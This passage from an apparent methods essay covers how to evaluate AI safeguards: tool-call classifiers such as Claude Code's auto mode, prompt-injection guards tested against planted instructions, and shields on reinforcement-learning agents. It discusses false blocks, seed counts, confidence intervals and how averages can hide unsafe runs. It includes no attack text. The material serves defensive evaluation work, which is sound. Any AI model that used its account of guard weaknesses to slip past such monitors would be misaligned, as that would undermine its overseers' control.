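This makes it risky to treat blocks as evidence of usefulness. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one team found a denial in roughly 10% of its sessions, which the company takes as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without dragging on legitimate tasks". But if 0.4% of acceptable calls are wrongly blocked, a session of 26 acceptable calls has about a 10% chance of a denial. If the team's sessions were about that long, every denial could have been a mistake. Labeling a sample of the denied actions would show roughly what share were mistakes.

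A false block doesn't always cost the agent the task, since it may find another way to finish. Researchers therefore have to measure task success directly. These are Ray's results for the strict guard, by type of task:

| Tasks | Episodes per condition | Calls blocked | Success, no guard | Success, strict guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 560 | 85% | 26.4% | 16.3% |
| Banking | 144 | 91% | 38.2% | 37.5% |
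| Team chat | 105 | 60% | 21.9% | 16.2% |
| Travel | 140 | 62% | 10.7% | 6.4% |
| All | 949 | 78% | 25.4% | 18.0% |

The guard lowered the overall completion rate by 7.4 percentage points. The agent completed 241 tasks without the guard, and the guard reduced that number by 70, or 29%. The 95% confidence intervals for the completion rate, 22.7% to 28.3% without the guard and 15.7% to 20.6% with it, don't overlap. Of the 70 lost tasks, 57 were office work, where the agent lost more than a third of its successes. No attack succeeded in office work even without the guard, so there was no measured gain in safety there.

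In the banking tasks, the guard blocked 91% of calls, the highest share of any group, but success fell by only one task. Ray doesn't explain why. Perhaps the agent kept retrying blocked calls until a version got through, which would raise the share of blocked calls without losing the task. Another guard in Ray's tests blocked only 35% of banking calls, yet success fell from 41% to 33%. With 144 episodes per condition, that fall could be chance, but there is clearly no fixed ratio between blocked calls and lost tasks.

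For reinforcement-learning agents, lost task performance appears in the return as well as in the success rate. The return should be calculated without penalties for overrides or violations, because these penalties can lower it even when the agent does its task equally well, as they could in the docking experiments of Hamilton and colleagues.

### Delay and the number of checks

A safeguard can correctly decide to block an action but do so too late to stop it. Or's "pre-commit intervention rate" counts an unsafe proposal as stopped only if the decision comes while the action can still be cancelled. If a safeguard intervenes on 95% of unsafe proposals but one in ten of those interventions is late, the pre-commit rate is 85.5%.

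Checks also take time and cost money, even when they find nothing wrong. Claude Code's auto mode sends each tool call through a classifier, which uses a small number of extra tokens (units of text a language model processes) per call, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Token use therefore grows with the number of calls, even if the classifier rarely denies one.

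Xiao and colleagues report the number of checks per task but leave out execution time because it depends on the hardware and the speed of a remote service. Counts are easier to compare between laboratories, but they don't show how long each check takes. A paper could report both and describe the hardware.

Their full system made 10 to 16 checks per task on average, depending on the type of risk, compared with 25 to 37 without a simple filter that skips unnecessary checks. It made 1.0 to 1.5 recoveries per task, roughly what the test design would produce, since every task included a hazardous part. The overhead on ordinary tasks might be quite different.

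A version that blocked risks without any recovery made far fewer checks than the full system, at 1 to 9 per task. But it safely completed only 0% to 15% of tasks, compared with 98% to 100% for the full system, and a task that fails early needs few checks. In tasks with instructions hidden in a tool's output, the blocking version made 4.3 checks per task and safely completed 8.9% of tasks. That is 48 checks per safely completed task, compared with 10 for the full system. Dividing the total number of checks by the number of safely completed tasks prevents a safeguard from looking efficient merely because it makes the agent fail.

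### Reading a results table

Yang and colleagues report most of these measures for a simulated robot that pours liquids in a laboratory. They deliberately chose a weak controller that often behaves unsafely.

| | Without LabGuard | With LabGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 10% | 40% |
| Violations per episode | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Collisions per episode | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Override rate | none | 3.2% |
| Steps per episode | 487 | 548 |
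| Time per episode | 24.1 s | 27.4 s |

Here the safeguard improved task success, which is plausible when the mistakes that break safety rules also spoil the task. The evidence is thin, though, because each row of the test used only three seeds with ten episodes each. Success rose from 3 of 30 episodes to 12 of 30. If the episodes are independent, the 95% confidence intervals are 3% to 26% and 25% to 58%. With only one component of LabGuard, a filter on the robot's movements, the robot succeeded in 9 of 30 episodes. Thirty episodes are too few to tell whether the full system is better than this filter alone.

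At an override rate of 3.2%, a 548-step episode has about 17 or 18 overrides, which prevent about two violations. Most of these overrides could still have been correct, since preventing one spill may take several corrections in a row. But the pouring test has no labels for individual actions, so its false-block rate is unknown.

The extra 3.3 seconds may not include the time spent on checks. The times work out to about 50 milliseconds per step for every version tested, so they were probably calculated from a fixed step length. If so, the extra time reflects only longer episodes. Average length also mixes successful and failed episodes, so a better measure of delay would compare tasks that the robot completes both with and without the safeguard.

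Yang and colleagues ran the robot live with the safeguard in place and counted the violations offline afterward. This avoids the problem of scoring a log, because the robot had already reacted to each override. It also allows a fair count for the robot without a safeguard. However, they call the offline scorer independent of the safeguard in the main text, but in the appendix they describe it as the same checker that the safeguard is built on. If the appendix is right, the 0.6 violations per episode include only the kinds of violation that LabGuard can detect. In a separate test, LabGuard had no check for 16 of the 70 unsafe scenarios.

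The results for 14 other laboratory tasks are harder to interpret. Success was higher with LabGuard in all 14, and LabGuard overrode the robot's actions on less than 0.5% of steps. The paper gives the sample size as 10 episodes per seed in one place and 30 in another, with three seeds in both, so the total is either 30 or 90 episodes. Neither total fits all the results. The paper reports an 85.0% success rate for stirring without the safeguard, which would require 25.5 successes out of 30 or 76.5 out of 90. The paper also has no violation count for the unguarded robot on these tasks, because the safeguard itself kept the log.

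## Deciding how many random seeds to run

Supporting a claim about a training method takes several training runs, however carefully the researcher measures violations, overrides and lost tasks. The number depends on how much results vary between runs, how small an effect the researcher wants to detect, and how rare the failures are.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* gives the best-known warning against using too few seeds. It compared two groups of five runs that differed only in their seeds and found t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Here t is the difference between the groups' averages divided by its standard error (the typical size of a difference due to chance), and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if both groups came from the same source. Because only the seeds differed, the statistically significant result was due to chance.

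The analysis itself is a poor model to copy, because the researchers averaged t-tests over the whole course of training, and neighboring points on a learning curve are not independent. A single test of five runs against five with t = −9.09 would give p below 0.001, so the published t and p values are probably separate averages. There are also 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and on average about six of them would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so one striking split shows that false alarms can happen but not how often they do.

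### Choosing a test

Colas and colleagues measured how often statistical tests give a false alarm by finding a difference between two groups of runs of the same algorithm. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 such runs and tested each pair. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test gave a false alarm slightly more than 5% of the time. A test based on the bootstrap, which resamples the observed runs to estimate how much their average could vary, did so about 10% of the time.

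They recommend Welch's test, which allows the two methods to have different spreads. This suits safeguards, which may change how much agents differ as well as their average performance. They advise against the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs, since so few runs can't represent the full range of outcomes. Welch's test can also produce false positives. When they compared an algorithm with an exact copy of itself, using five seeds for each, the test gave p = 0.031. They suggest setting the threshold somewhat below 5% to compensate.

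### The sample-size formula

A test can also miss a real difference, and with few seeds this is much more common than a false alarm. The standard formula for the number of training runs per method is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

- $\Delta$ is the smallest true difference between the methods that the researcher wants to detect.
- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs of the same method, which the formula assumes is equal for both.
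- $z_\alpha$ sets the false-alarm rate. It is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level.
- $z_\beta$ sets the power, the chance of detecting a true difference of size $\Delta$. It is 0.84 for 80% power.

With $n$ runs per method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. The observed difference passes the test if it is at least $z_\alpha$ standard errors from zero. For it to pass 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another $z_\beta$ standard errors beyond that. So $\Delta = (z_\alpha+z_\beta)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, and solving for $n$ gives the formula.

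Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, subtitled *What Broke & Why*, works this out for language models with $\sigma = 0.05$, or five percentage points:

| Difference to detect | Calculation | Seeds per method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 × 0.0025 × 7.85 / 0.0025 = 15.7 | 16 |
| 3 points | 2 × 0.0025 × 7.85 / 0.0009 = 43.6 | 44 |
| 2 points | 2 × 0.0025 × 7.85 / 0.0004 = 98.1 | 99 |

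Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of seeds needed. The formula treats $\sigma$ as known, but a t-test estimates it from the same runs, which adds about one seed to each figure.

With the same spread and only three seeds per method, a t-test would detect a real 5-point difference about 16% of the time. The observed difference would typically have to be about 11 points to count as significant, so the few studies that did detect the effect would report it at more than twice its true size. (One of Verma's captions calls a 5-point gain defensible at three seeds, but this contradicts the table it describes.)

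Colas and colleagues give an example of a real difference that a test with five seeds missed. With five seeds, two variants of an algorithm had average returns of 3,523 and 4,905, and p was 0.1. Given the spread between runs, the test had a 51% chance of missing a difference that large with five seeds and a 19% chance with ten. With ten seeds, p was 0.0037. Their power calculation is for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would need 12 or 13 seeds.

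Papers on safeguards usually make many comparisons. A paper that compares two methods on five environments with three measures each makes 15. If the safeguard had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, there would be a 54% chance of at least one significant result. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 15 comparisons, this raises $z_\alpha$ to 2.94 and the number of seeds required from 16 to 29. Naming one main comparison before training starts avoids the need for these extra seeds.

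Reducing $\sigma$ can also lower the number of seeds needed, because $n$ depends on its square. Verma found that training with weights compressed to 4 bits had about a third of the usual spread between runs, which cut the seeds needed for one claim from 56 to about 7. A result obtained this way applies only to the compressed setup. Verma had earlier claimed, from a single seed, that this compression does not reduce quality, and had to retract it.

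### Estimating the spread between runs

The $\sigma$ in the formula has to come from separate training runs. Verma points out that variation between checkpoints of one run, or between test questions, doesn't measure how much results vary between runs. Teams usually estimate $\sigma$ with a pilot study, in which they train a few agents and calculate the standard deviation of their results.

A small pilot is nearly useless for deciding how many seeds to run, because it gives too imprecise an estimate of the standard deviation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which describes fine-tuning a language model to reason in Greek, three runs gave a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. For a 5-point difference, the formula gives 13 seeds at the central estimate, 4 at the lower end of the interval and 482 at the upper end.

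Pilots also tend to underestimate the spread. A pilot of five runs gives an estimate of the standard deviation that is at least 40% too low about one time in six. Colas and colleagues show that if this happened for both methods, a team that needed 17 seeds would run only 7. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more seeds in the main experiment than the formula gives. Even with 20 runs, an estimate of 0.05 has a 95% interval of about 0.038 to 0.073, so the number of seeds needed to detect a 5-point difference could be from 10 to 34.

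A 20-run pilot for each method takes more compute than the 16-seed experiment it is supposed to plan, so I doubt many teams will run one. A more realistic option is to run as many seeds as the budget allows and use the formula in reverse to calculate the smallest difference the experiment could have detected. The team should fix the number of seeds in advance, because adding seeds until the result becomes significant raises the false-alarm rate well above 5%.

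Some measures vary more across seeds than others. In the Greek experiment, the model reasoned entirely in Greek in all three runs, and the average length of its reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, but the share of answers without the required final line ranged from 3% to 41%. Similarly, enough seeds to estimate an override rate could be far too few to estimate a violation rate.

### Finding the unsafe runs

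Comparing averages is a poor way to detect a method that usually produces safe agents but occasionally produces a dangerous one. In the earlier example, one of ten agents violates the constraint in 80% of its episodes and the other nine never do. If a second method yields ten agents with no violations, Welch's test gives t = 1 and p = 0.34. The result would be the same if the one unsafe agent had violations in only 8% of its episodes, because the difference in averages and its standard error are both proportional to that agent's violation rate.

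It is better to ask how likely the experiment was to produce a bad run at all. If a share $q$ of training runs yields an unsafe agent, the chance that $n$ runs include at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If 20% of training runs produce an unsafe agent ($q$ = 20%), a study with three seeds has a 49% chance of seeing at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes 14 seeds. If the fault affects 5% of runs, it takes 59 seeds, and if it affects 1%, it takes 299.

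The table compares common seed counts. The second column assumes a standard deviation of 5 points between runs and a two-sided t-test with 80% power. The last column is the 95% upper bound on the share of unsafe runs when none is observed.

| Seeds per method | Smallest detectable difference | Chance of seeing a 20% fault | Upper bound after no unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 points | 49% | 63% |
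| 5 | 10 points | 67% | 45% |
| 10 | 6.6 points | 89% | 26% |
| 30 | 3.7 points | 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 2.0 points | over 99.9% | 3.0% |

These chances assume that testing always exposes an unsafe agent. An agent with violations in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance of passing 100 test episodes without one. If all the unsafe agents were like this, ten seeds would reveal the 20% fault only 74% of the time. Longer tests would raise that chance in this case. The researcher has to define "unsafe agent" before looking at the results, for example as one with violations in more than 1% of episodes.

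A study needs far more seeds to show that a safeguard makes bad runs rarer than to observe a single bad run. To detect a fall from 20% of runs to 5%, it needs about 75 runs per method. Finding two unsafe agents out of ten without the safeguard and none out of ten with it is weak evidence that the safeguard works (p = 0.47).

Averages can hide unsafe runs even when a study has enough seeds to find them. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, trained agents to cross slippery grids without falling into pits, with a shield built from the agents' own experience. They repeated every experiment 30 times and plotted the best and worst runs as well as the average. On the largest grid of one type, the number of violations still varied widely between runs at the end of training. They suspect that some of the learned models lacked information relevant to safety.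 *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) reports the share of its 30 seeds that were safe throughout, which is the figure needed to decide how many seeds to run.

### Seed counts in published work

According to Colas and colleagues, every paper reviewed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* used five seeds or fewer. Papers on safeguards now range from three seeds to 100:

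- Three: Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, for the returns of a simulated train controller.
- Five: *RECREG* (2026), on the Atari game Seaquest, and *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on small grid worlds.
- Ten: *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), as well as *CRAX* and the ablation study by Hamilton and colleagues.
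- Thirty: Tappler and colleagues and *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*.
- One hundred: Brorholt and colleagues, for each of 21 configurations.

The number of seeds seems to depend more on how much computation each run takes than on what the claim requires. Tappler and colleagues could run 30 repetitions because their agents learn a small table of values on a desktop computer, while Atari agents need large neural networks.

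Feng and colleagues ran only three seeds, but their safety claim doesn't depend on the seeds. It depends on their proof that the shield keeps the probability of a crash below a chosen limit, and on the proof's assumptions. The seeds do matter for their performance claims, one of which is that a learned strategy for updating the shield matches the best hand-written one. Three seeds are weak support for that, because with so few runs two strategies can easily look equal when they aren't.

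Five seeds can be enough when the difference between methods is large. On one of the safety rules in *RECREG*, the new shield had a violation rate of 4.4 per 10,000, compared with 25.6 for PPO-Lagrangian, and the spread between runs was much smaller than that difference. Another shielding method, AMBS, had a rate of 4.2. Five seeds are enough to show that both shields violate the rule far less often than PPO-Lagrangian, but not to rank the two shields.

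The number of seeds given in a caption may also not apply to the whole plot. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, runs stopped at different times, so the later parts of the return curves average fewer than 30 seeds.

### Language models

Researchers testing a guard on a finished language model can rerun the same agent, which takes much less compute than retraining it, but many still don't. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes a single run per task as standard practice, and found variation between runs even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis for agents that fix software bugs, in which detecting a 2-point gain took about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36. If that analysis used the formula above, the standard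 deviation between runs was about 1.5 points. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports a similar standard deviation of 1.8 points for GPT-6 Astra over five runs of 50 computer tasks.

Retraining can produce a much larger spread. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents trained a small language model, with three seeds for each agent. Most standard deviations were between one and three points, but those for the model trained by OpenAI's Codex were 0.7 points on medical questions and 6.9 on code. If the 6.9-point estimate is accurate, detecting a 5-point difference on code would require 30 seeds per method. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore warns against borrowing a variance estimate from another model or set of tasks.

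Picking a supposedly good seed doesn't help. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) tested the common belief that seed 42 gives better results and found no seed that was consistently best across tasks.

Safety varies between fine-tuning runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports fine-tuning models five times on the same data with different seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Fine-tuning clearly increased harmfulness over the original model in every case, so five seeds were enough for that conclusion. But if a developer fine-tuned this model once without a new safety method and once with it, and the score fell from 0.82 to 0.73, the seed alone could explain the improvement.

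### When training is too costly to repeat

Some teams can afford only one training run. *SHARD* (2026), a paper on a safety fine-tuning method, reports that retraining every model from several seeds was too expensive. The researchers instead kept the trained weights fixed and generated five answers to each prompt. The results barely changed, which suggests that randomness in the answers doesn't explain the reported effects. The paper acknowledges that repeated sampling is no substitute for retraining.

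More test episodes have the same limitation. Suppose the true violation rates of agents from different runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, and each agent is tested on $m$ episodes. If $p$ is the typical violation rate, the variance of the measured rates is approximately

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{m}.$$

More test episodes per agent shrink only the second term. With $p$ = 10%, $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ = 5 points and 100 episodes per agent, the measured rates have a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, and detecting a 5-point difference takes 22 seeds per method. With 10,000 episodes per agent, the standard deviation falls only to 5.0 points, and detecting the same difference takes 16 seeds. The extra testing saves six training runs per method, which may be worthwhile if testing takes very little compute, but no amount of testing reduces the number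 of seeds below 16.

A team with a fixed budget can often run more seeds by training fewer variants. Thirty training runs could cover ten variants with three seeds each, or three variants (the safeguard, the baseline and one ablation) with ten seeds each. The second plan allows fewer comparisons, but their results are much more likely to be correct. A team could also repeat a smaller version of the experiment many times to look for unsafe runs, although the spread across those runs may not match that of the full-sized model.

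Verma argues that one seed is acceptable for some measurements, such as speed, if the researcher repeats the measurement and shows that it is stable. The time a safeguard takes to check an action probably qualifies, but the effect of training on violations does not, because it changes from seed to seed.

A team that does only one training run has to limit its claim to the agent it tested. A claim such as "This agent had violations in 2% of 5,000 episodes with the safeguard and 9% without it" can be well supported, and it may be all that a company deploying that agent needs.

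## Reporting the spread across seeds

However many training runs a team does, it has to tell readers how much the resulting agents differ. Most papers do this with a single number after a ± sign, often without explaining what the number measures. Hamilton and colleagues, for example, report a docking success of 0.853 ± 0.354 for PPO agents trained with the explicit simplex safeguard and no penalty, based on ten training runs with 100 test episodes each. The 0.354 contains no information about how much the ten agents differ, though many readers would assume that is what it measures.

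### What the number after ± can mean

Four quantities commonly follow a ± sign or appear as a shaded band on a plot:

- The standard deviation is the typical distance between a single value and the average. It doesn't shrink as the amount of data grows.
- The standard error is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of independent values. It is the typical error in the average, so it does shrink.
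- A 95% confidence interval is the standard error times a multiplier. The multiplier is 1.96 for large samples, but 2.26 for ten runs, 2.78 for five and 4.30 for three.
- The range goes from the lowest value to the highest.

Each of these can describe episodes or training runs, so an unexplained ± has up to eight meanings. With three seeds, a "95%" interval computed with 1.96 instead of the small-sample multiplier contains the true average only about 81% of the time, and error bars of one standard error contain it about 58% of the time.

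Shaded bands are just as ambiguous. Brorholt and colleagues shade one standard deviation over 100 repetitions, while Hamilton and colleagues shade a 95% confidence interval over ten runs. A 95% confidence interval for the mean of the 100 repetitions would be about a fifth as wide as the band Brorholt and colleagues drew.

### Two sets of runs with the same printed result

As with the 34% success rate discussed earlier, the ± here is the standard deviation over pooled episodes, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$:

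$$\sqrt{0.853 \times 0.147} = 0.354.$$

This agrees with the published figure to all four printed decimals (0.3541), so any reader could have calculated it from the 0.853.

Two invented sets of ten runs show how much this leaves out. In the even set, every agent has a true success rate of 85.3%. In the uneven set, eight agents always dock, one docks in 53% of episodes and one never docks, so the mean is also 85.3%. The even set's figures over runs are typical for 100 test episodes per agent.

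| What the paper prints after 0.853 | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation over episodes | ±0.354 | ±0.354 |
| Standard error, treating episodes as independent | ±0.011 | ±0.011 |
| 95% interval, treating episodes as independent | ±0.022 | ±0.022 |
| Standard deviation over runs | ±0.035 | ±0.334 |
| Standard error over runs | ±0.011 | ±0.106 |
| 95% interval over runs | ±0.025 | ±0.24 |
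| Range over runs | about 0.80 to 0.91 | 0 to 1 |

The three figures based on episodes are the same for both sets. The interval over runs is almost ten times wider for the uneven set, and readers can tell only from that interval that another training run might produce an agent that can't dock. The uneven set splits 853 successes as unequally as possible among ten runs of 100 episodes, so the real interval for Hamilton and colleagues' agents could be anything up to ±0.24.

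Readers can often work out what a ± means even when the measure isn't a yes-or-no outcome. The pendulum agents with one short episode in 1,000 have a ± of 6.1 on their average episode length. A standard deviation over the ten runs would be only about 0.6, so the 6.1 describes the spread across pooled episodes.

The study's graphs are more informative than its tables because their shading shows variation between runs. Hamilton and colleagues note that the shaded intervals are narrower for agents trained with penalties, which suggests that penalties make the outcome depend less on the seed. But part of the narrowing in the return probably occurs because agents that keep to the speed limit avoid a deduction that can exceed 20 points per episode, so their returns have less room to vary.

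### Variation within runs and between runs

The pooled standard deviation can't distinguish the two sets because it mixes two sources of variation. Let $p_i$ be the success rate of run $i$ and $\bar p$ the average over runs. If all runs have the same number of episodes, the total variance splits exactly:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{within runs}} + \underbrace{\text{average of } (p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{between runs}}.$$

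The total variance is 0.125 for both sets. In the even set, it is all within runs, because every agent has the same rate and episodes differ only by chance. In the uneven set, 0.025 is within runs and 0.100 is between them. Nine of those ten agents are entirely predictable, and only the one that docks 53% of the time varies from episode to episode.

In practice, a team has only measured rates, which differ partly by chance, but it can estimate that part and subtract it. Suppose ten agents average 85% over 100 episodes each, and their measured rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15/100}$, or 3.6 points. Subtracting the variances gives a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{5^2-3.6^2}$, or 3.5 points, for the agents' true rates. If the difference under the root is negative, the data provide no evidence that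 the agents differ.

### Calculating an interval over runs

The calculation first reduces each run to one value, such as its success rate over 100 episodes or its violations per episode. The ten values then go into the ordinary confidence interval formula, with the multiplier for a sample of ten. This is easy and gives a sensible answer when the runs are fairly similar.

When runs are very uneven, the formula can give impossible values, as it does for the uneven set, where the interval runs from 61% to 109%. The bootstrap avoids this. The team draws ten runs at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this at least 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the averages. For the uneven set, this gives an interval from about 65% to 100%.

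The team needs to draw whole runs and keep each run's episodes together. If it draws 1,000 individual episodes instead, it gets an interval from about 83% to 87.5% for either set, because mixing the episodes discards the information about which agent produced them.

With few runs, though, the bootstrap is unreliable. When Colas and colleagues compared two variants of an algorithm with five seeds each, the bootstrap interval for the difference in return was 795 to 2,692, which excludes zero. Welch's test, applied to the same averages and standard deviations, gives an interval of about −360 to 3,130. With ten seeds, the bootstrap interval was 732 to 2,612, almost as wide as before. Doubling the number of seeds should have narrowed it by about 30%, so the interval with five seeds was probably much too narrow.

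A bootstrap also can't produce an outcome that never occurred. If none of the ten agents has a violation, neither does any resample, and the interval runs from zero to zero. The upper bound for zero events is the right figure to report in that case.

### Clusters in language-model tests

Tests of language-model agents have the same problem even when there is only one model and no training, because their episodes often come in clusters that share a task. Ray's 949 episodes seem to be combinations of 97 user requests and 35 planted instructions. If the agent can't handle a request, it will probably fail each time that request appears, whichever planted instruction accompanies it.

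The effect on the uncertainty depends on the number of episodes per cluster, $m$, and the correlation $\rho$ between outcomes in the same cluster. Compared with independent episodes, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Ray's 95% interval for the unguarded agent's completion rate is about ±2.8 points, which is what 949 independent episodes would give. However, there are about ten episodes per request. If the correlation between episodes of the same request is 0.5, the variance is more than five times as large, and the interval grows to about ±6.4 points. The true correlation could be higher or lower, and calculating it requires the results for each request.

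Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for this situation. The method adds up the deviations from the overall average within each cluster and then squares each total, so it does not treat failures in the same cluster as independent. With training runs as the clusters, it gives a standard error of 0.100 for the uneven set, close to the 0.106 from using one value per run.

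The right cluster depends on the measure. It is probably the user request for task completion, but it may be the planted instruction for attack success, since a well-written attack is likely to work alongside many different requests. A team that repeats every task five times should also group the repetitions by task. Otherwise it could make its interval as narrow as it liked by rerunning the same tasks.

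### Pairing runs

Separate intervals are a poor way to compare two methods. Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the methods is statistically significant, and they don't account for any pairing between the runs. If the runs share starting conditions, it is better to subtract one method's result from the other's for each pair and calculate an interval from the differences.

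Suppose two methods each have a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, and a team trains ten agents with each. If the runs are unrelated, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±4.7 points. If the team pairs the runs by seed and the paired results have a correlation of 0.6, the interval shrinks to ±3.2 points. An unpaired comparison would need roughly twice as many runs to be that precise.

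Hamilton and colleagues used the same ten seeds for every configuration, so the results of any two configurations could be paired by seed. Pairing may not help much when comparing training methods, because two reinforcement-learning runs that start from the same weights soon collect different experience. If the paired results are uncorrelated, pairing makes the interval slightly wider (±5.1 points in this example).

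Pairing is most useful for testing the same trained agents with the safeguard on and off. The agents docked in 85.3% of episodes with the safeguard and 83.2% without it. The ten paired differences would show whether they all got slightly worse or a single agent lost 21 percentage points.

### Override counts that fall below zero

A symmetric ± works badly for counts that are usually near zero but occasionally large. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of training with a projection safeguard. One treats the safeguard as part of the environment and the other as part of the policy. They trained each version seven times and tested it on ten random seeds.

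In the pendulum task, agents trained with A2C, a standard learning algorithm, averaged 170 overrides with no penalty. A small penalty for the size of each correction reduced this to 1.04 ± 2.82. The lower end of that range is −1.78, but the number of overrides cannot be negative.

Both ways of treating the safeguard give 1.04 ± 2.82. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent for algorithms like A2C, so the same training produced the same agents, and the second figure doesn't independently confirm the first.

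The captions describe the figures as means and standard deviations without specifying whether they cover runs or episodes. The ± is almost certainly the standard deviation over 70 pooled episodes, from seven agents with ten test episodes each. Nearly all the average override counts in the tables are multiples of 1/70, to the precision printed, which fits that total. The standard deviations are also too large to cover runs. If seven runs average 1.04 overrides, their standard deviation can be at most 2.76, when one run has all the overrides, and the reported value is higher.

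An average of 1.04 overrides per episode with a standard deviation of 2.82 could come from overrides in as few as 9 of the 70 episodes or as many as about 50. At least one episode must have had nine or more overrides. The median, the share of episodes with any override and the largest count would describe these results much better than the standard deviation does.

An average can also be a poor summary when most counts are near the minimum or maximum. In a navigation task where an episode seems to have at most 100 overrides, A2C agents without a penalty averaged 56.93 ± 44.75. If every episode had either 0 or 100 overrides, with the same average, the standard deviation would be 49.5, only slightly higher. Most episodes must therefore have had very few overrides or nearly 100. The published figures don't show whether some agents were always overridden or every agent was overridden on difficult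 layouts.

### When trimming hides the unsafe run

Because of results like these, many researchers prefer the interquartile mean, which Agarwal and colleagues recommended for reinforcement learning in 2021. It discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. One extreme run therefore can't dominate it as it can an ordinary mean, and it is usually less noisy than the median because it uses more of the data.

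Markgraf and colleagues use the interquartile mean for their main comparison of returns, with 95% bootstrap intervals. The interquartile mean is a sensible measure of typical performance. One of their versions had "several non-convergent runs" out of seven, and the problem was still visible in their training curves. If only one had failed, trimming would have removed it from the interquartile mean.

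The pendulum agents with the small penalty may be an example. Their return was −32.90 ± 57.86. If 60 of the 70 episodes had a return of −10 and the other ten had −170, the mean would be −32.9 and the standard deviation 56, close to the published figures. Those ten bad episodes could all come from one failed agent, or they could be spread among all seven agents, if each did badly from one or two of the ten starting positions. An interquartile mean over the 70 episodes would be −10 in both cases.

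The runs that the interquartile mean discards can be the ones that matter most for safety. The interquartile mean of the uneven set is 100%, although one agent never docks. In the earlier example where one of ten agents is unsafe, the mean violation rate is 8% but the interquartile mean is zero. A bootstrap interval over whole runs would reach roughly 10%, which is a useful hint of the problem, but a reader who looked only at the interquartile mean would conclude that the method was perfectly safe.

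A paper can use the interquartile mean for return and the ordinary mean for violations, as long as it also reports the worst run. Averaging only the best-performing runs, which Colas and colleagues write that some papers do, is much harder to defend. If runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, averaging the best five of ten adds nearly 4 points to the result without any improvement in the method.

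The worst run tends to get worse as the number of seeds grows, so the worst of 30 runs will usually be worse than the worst of five from an equally good method. It is also partly bad luck. In the even set, the worst of the ten agents would typically score about 80%, although its true rate is 85.3% like the others. Testing the worst agent again on new episodes shows whether it is really different. An agent that scored 80% by chance will probably move back toward 85%, and one that never docks will still fail.

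With ten or even 30 runs, a plot can show one dot per run next to the mean and its interval, and a table can list every value, so there is no need to choose a single summary. For the uneven set, the list would be 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 53 and 0. This fits on one line, and readers can calculate any of the other measures from it.

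## Laying out results so that papers can be compared

Even with the results of every run, readers can't compare two methods fairly unless both were tested under the same conditions. If one method's robots start further from danger, or the researcher spends longer adjusting its settings, that method can look better even if its safeguard is no better.

### Conditions that have to match

Hamilton and colleagues found that some safe-learning studies gave the ordinary agents a wider range of starting states, let them continue after unrecoverable crashes, or left their settings at the defaults. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these differences. They don't say how many studies they tried to replicate, so the finding is a good reason to check for unequal conditions but doesn't show how common they are.

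Different starting states alone can produce a large difference in violation rates. Suppose a robot has a violation in 2% of episodes that start in open space and in 20% of those that start beside a hazard. Two identical agents will have violation rates of 2% and 11% if one always starts in open space and the other starts half its episodes in each place. Safe agents sometimes need a narrower range of starting states. For example, the safety proof that Krasowski and colleagues give holds only if the system starts in a state that the safeguard has verified as safe. Starting the ordinary agents in the same states keeps the comparison fair.

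If the simulation continues after a crash, the ordinary agents have to learn what to do next as well as how to do the task, while the safe agents rarely or never crash. Hamilton and colleagues end the episode in their pendulum task when the pole tips too far, because otherwise the agents would also have to learn to swing it back up. They let the spacecraft continue after speeding, since a real one could slow down. But if episodes end early and most rewards are negative, an agent may learn to fail quickly to stop losing points, so Hamilton and colleagues added 5 points to the reward for every pendulum step.

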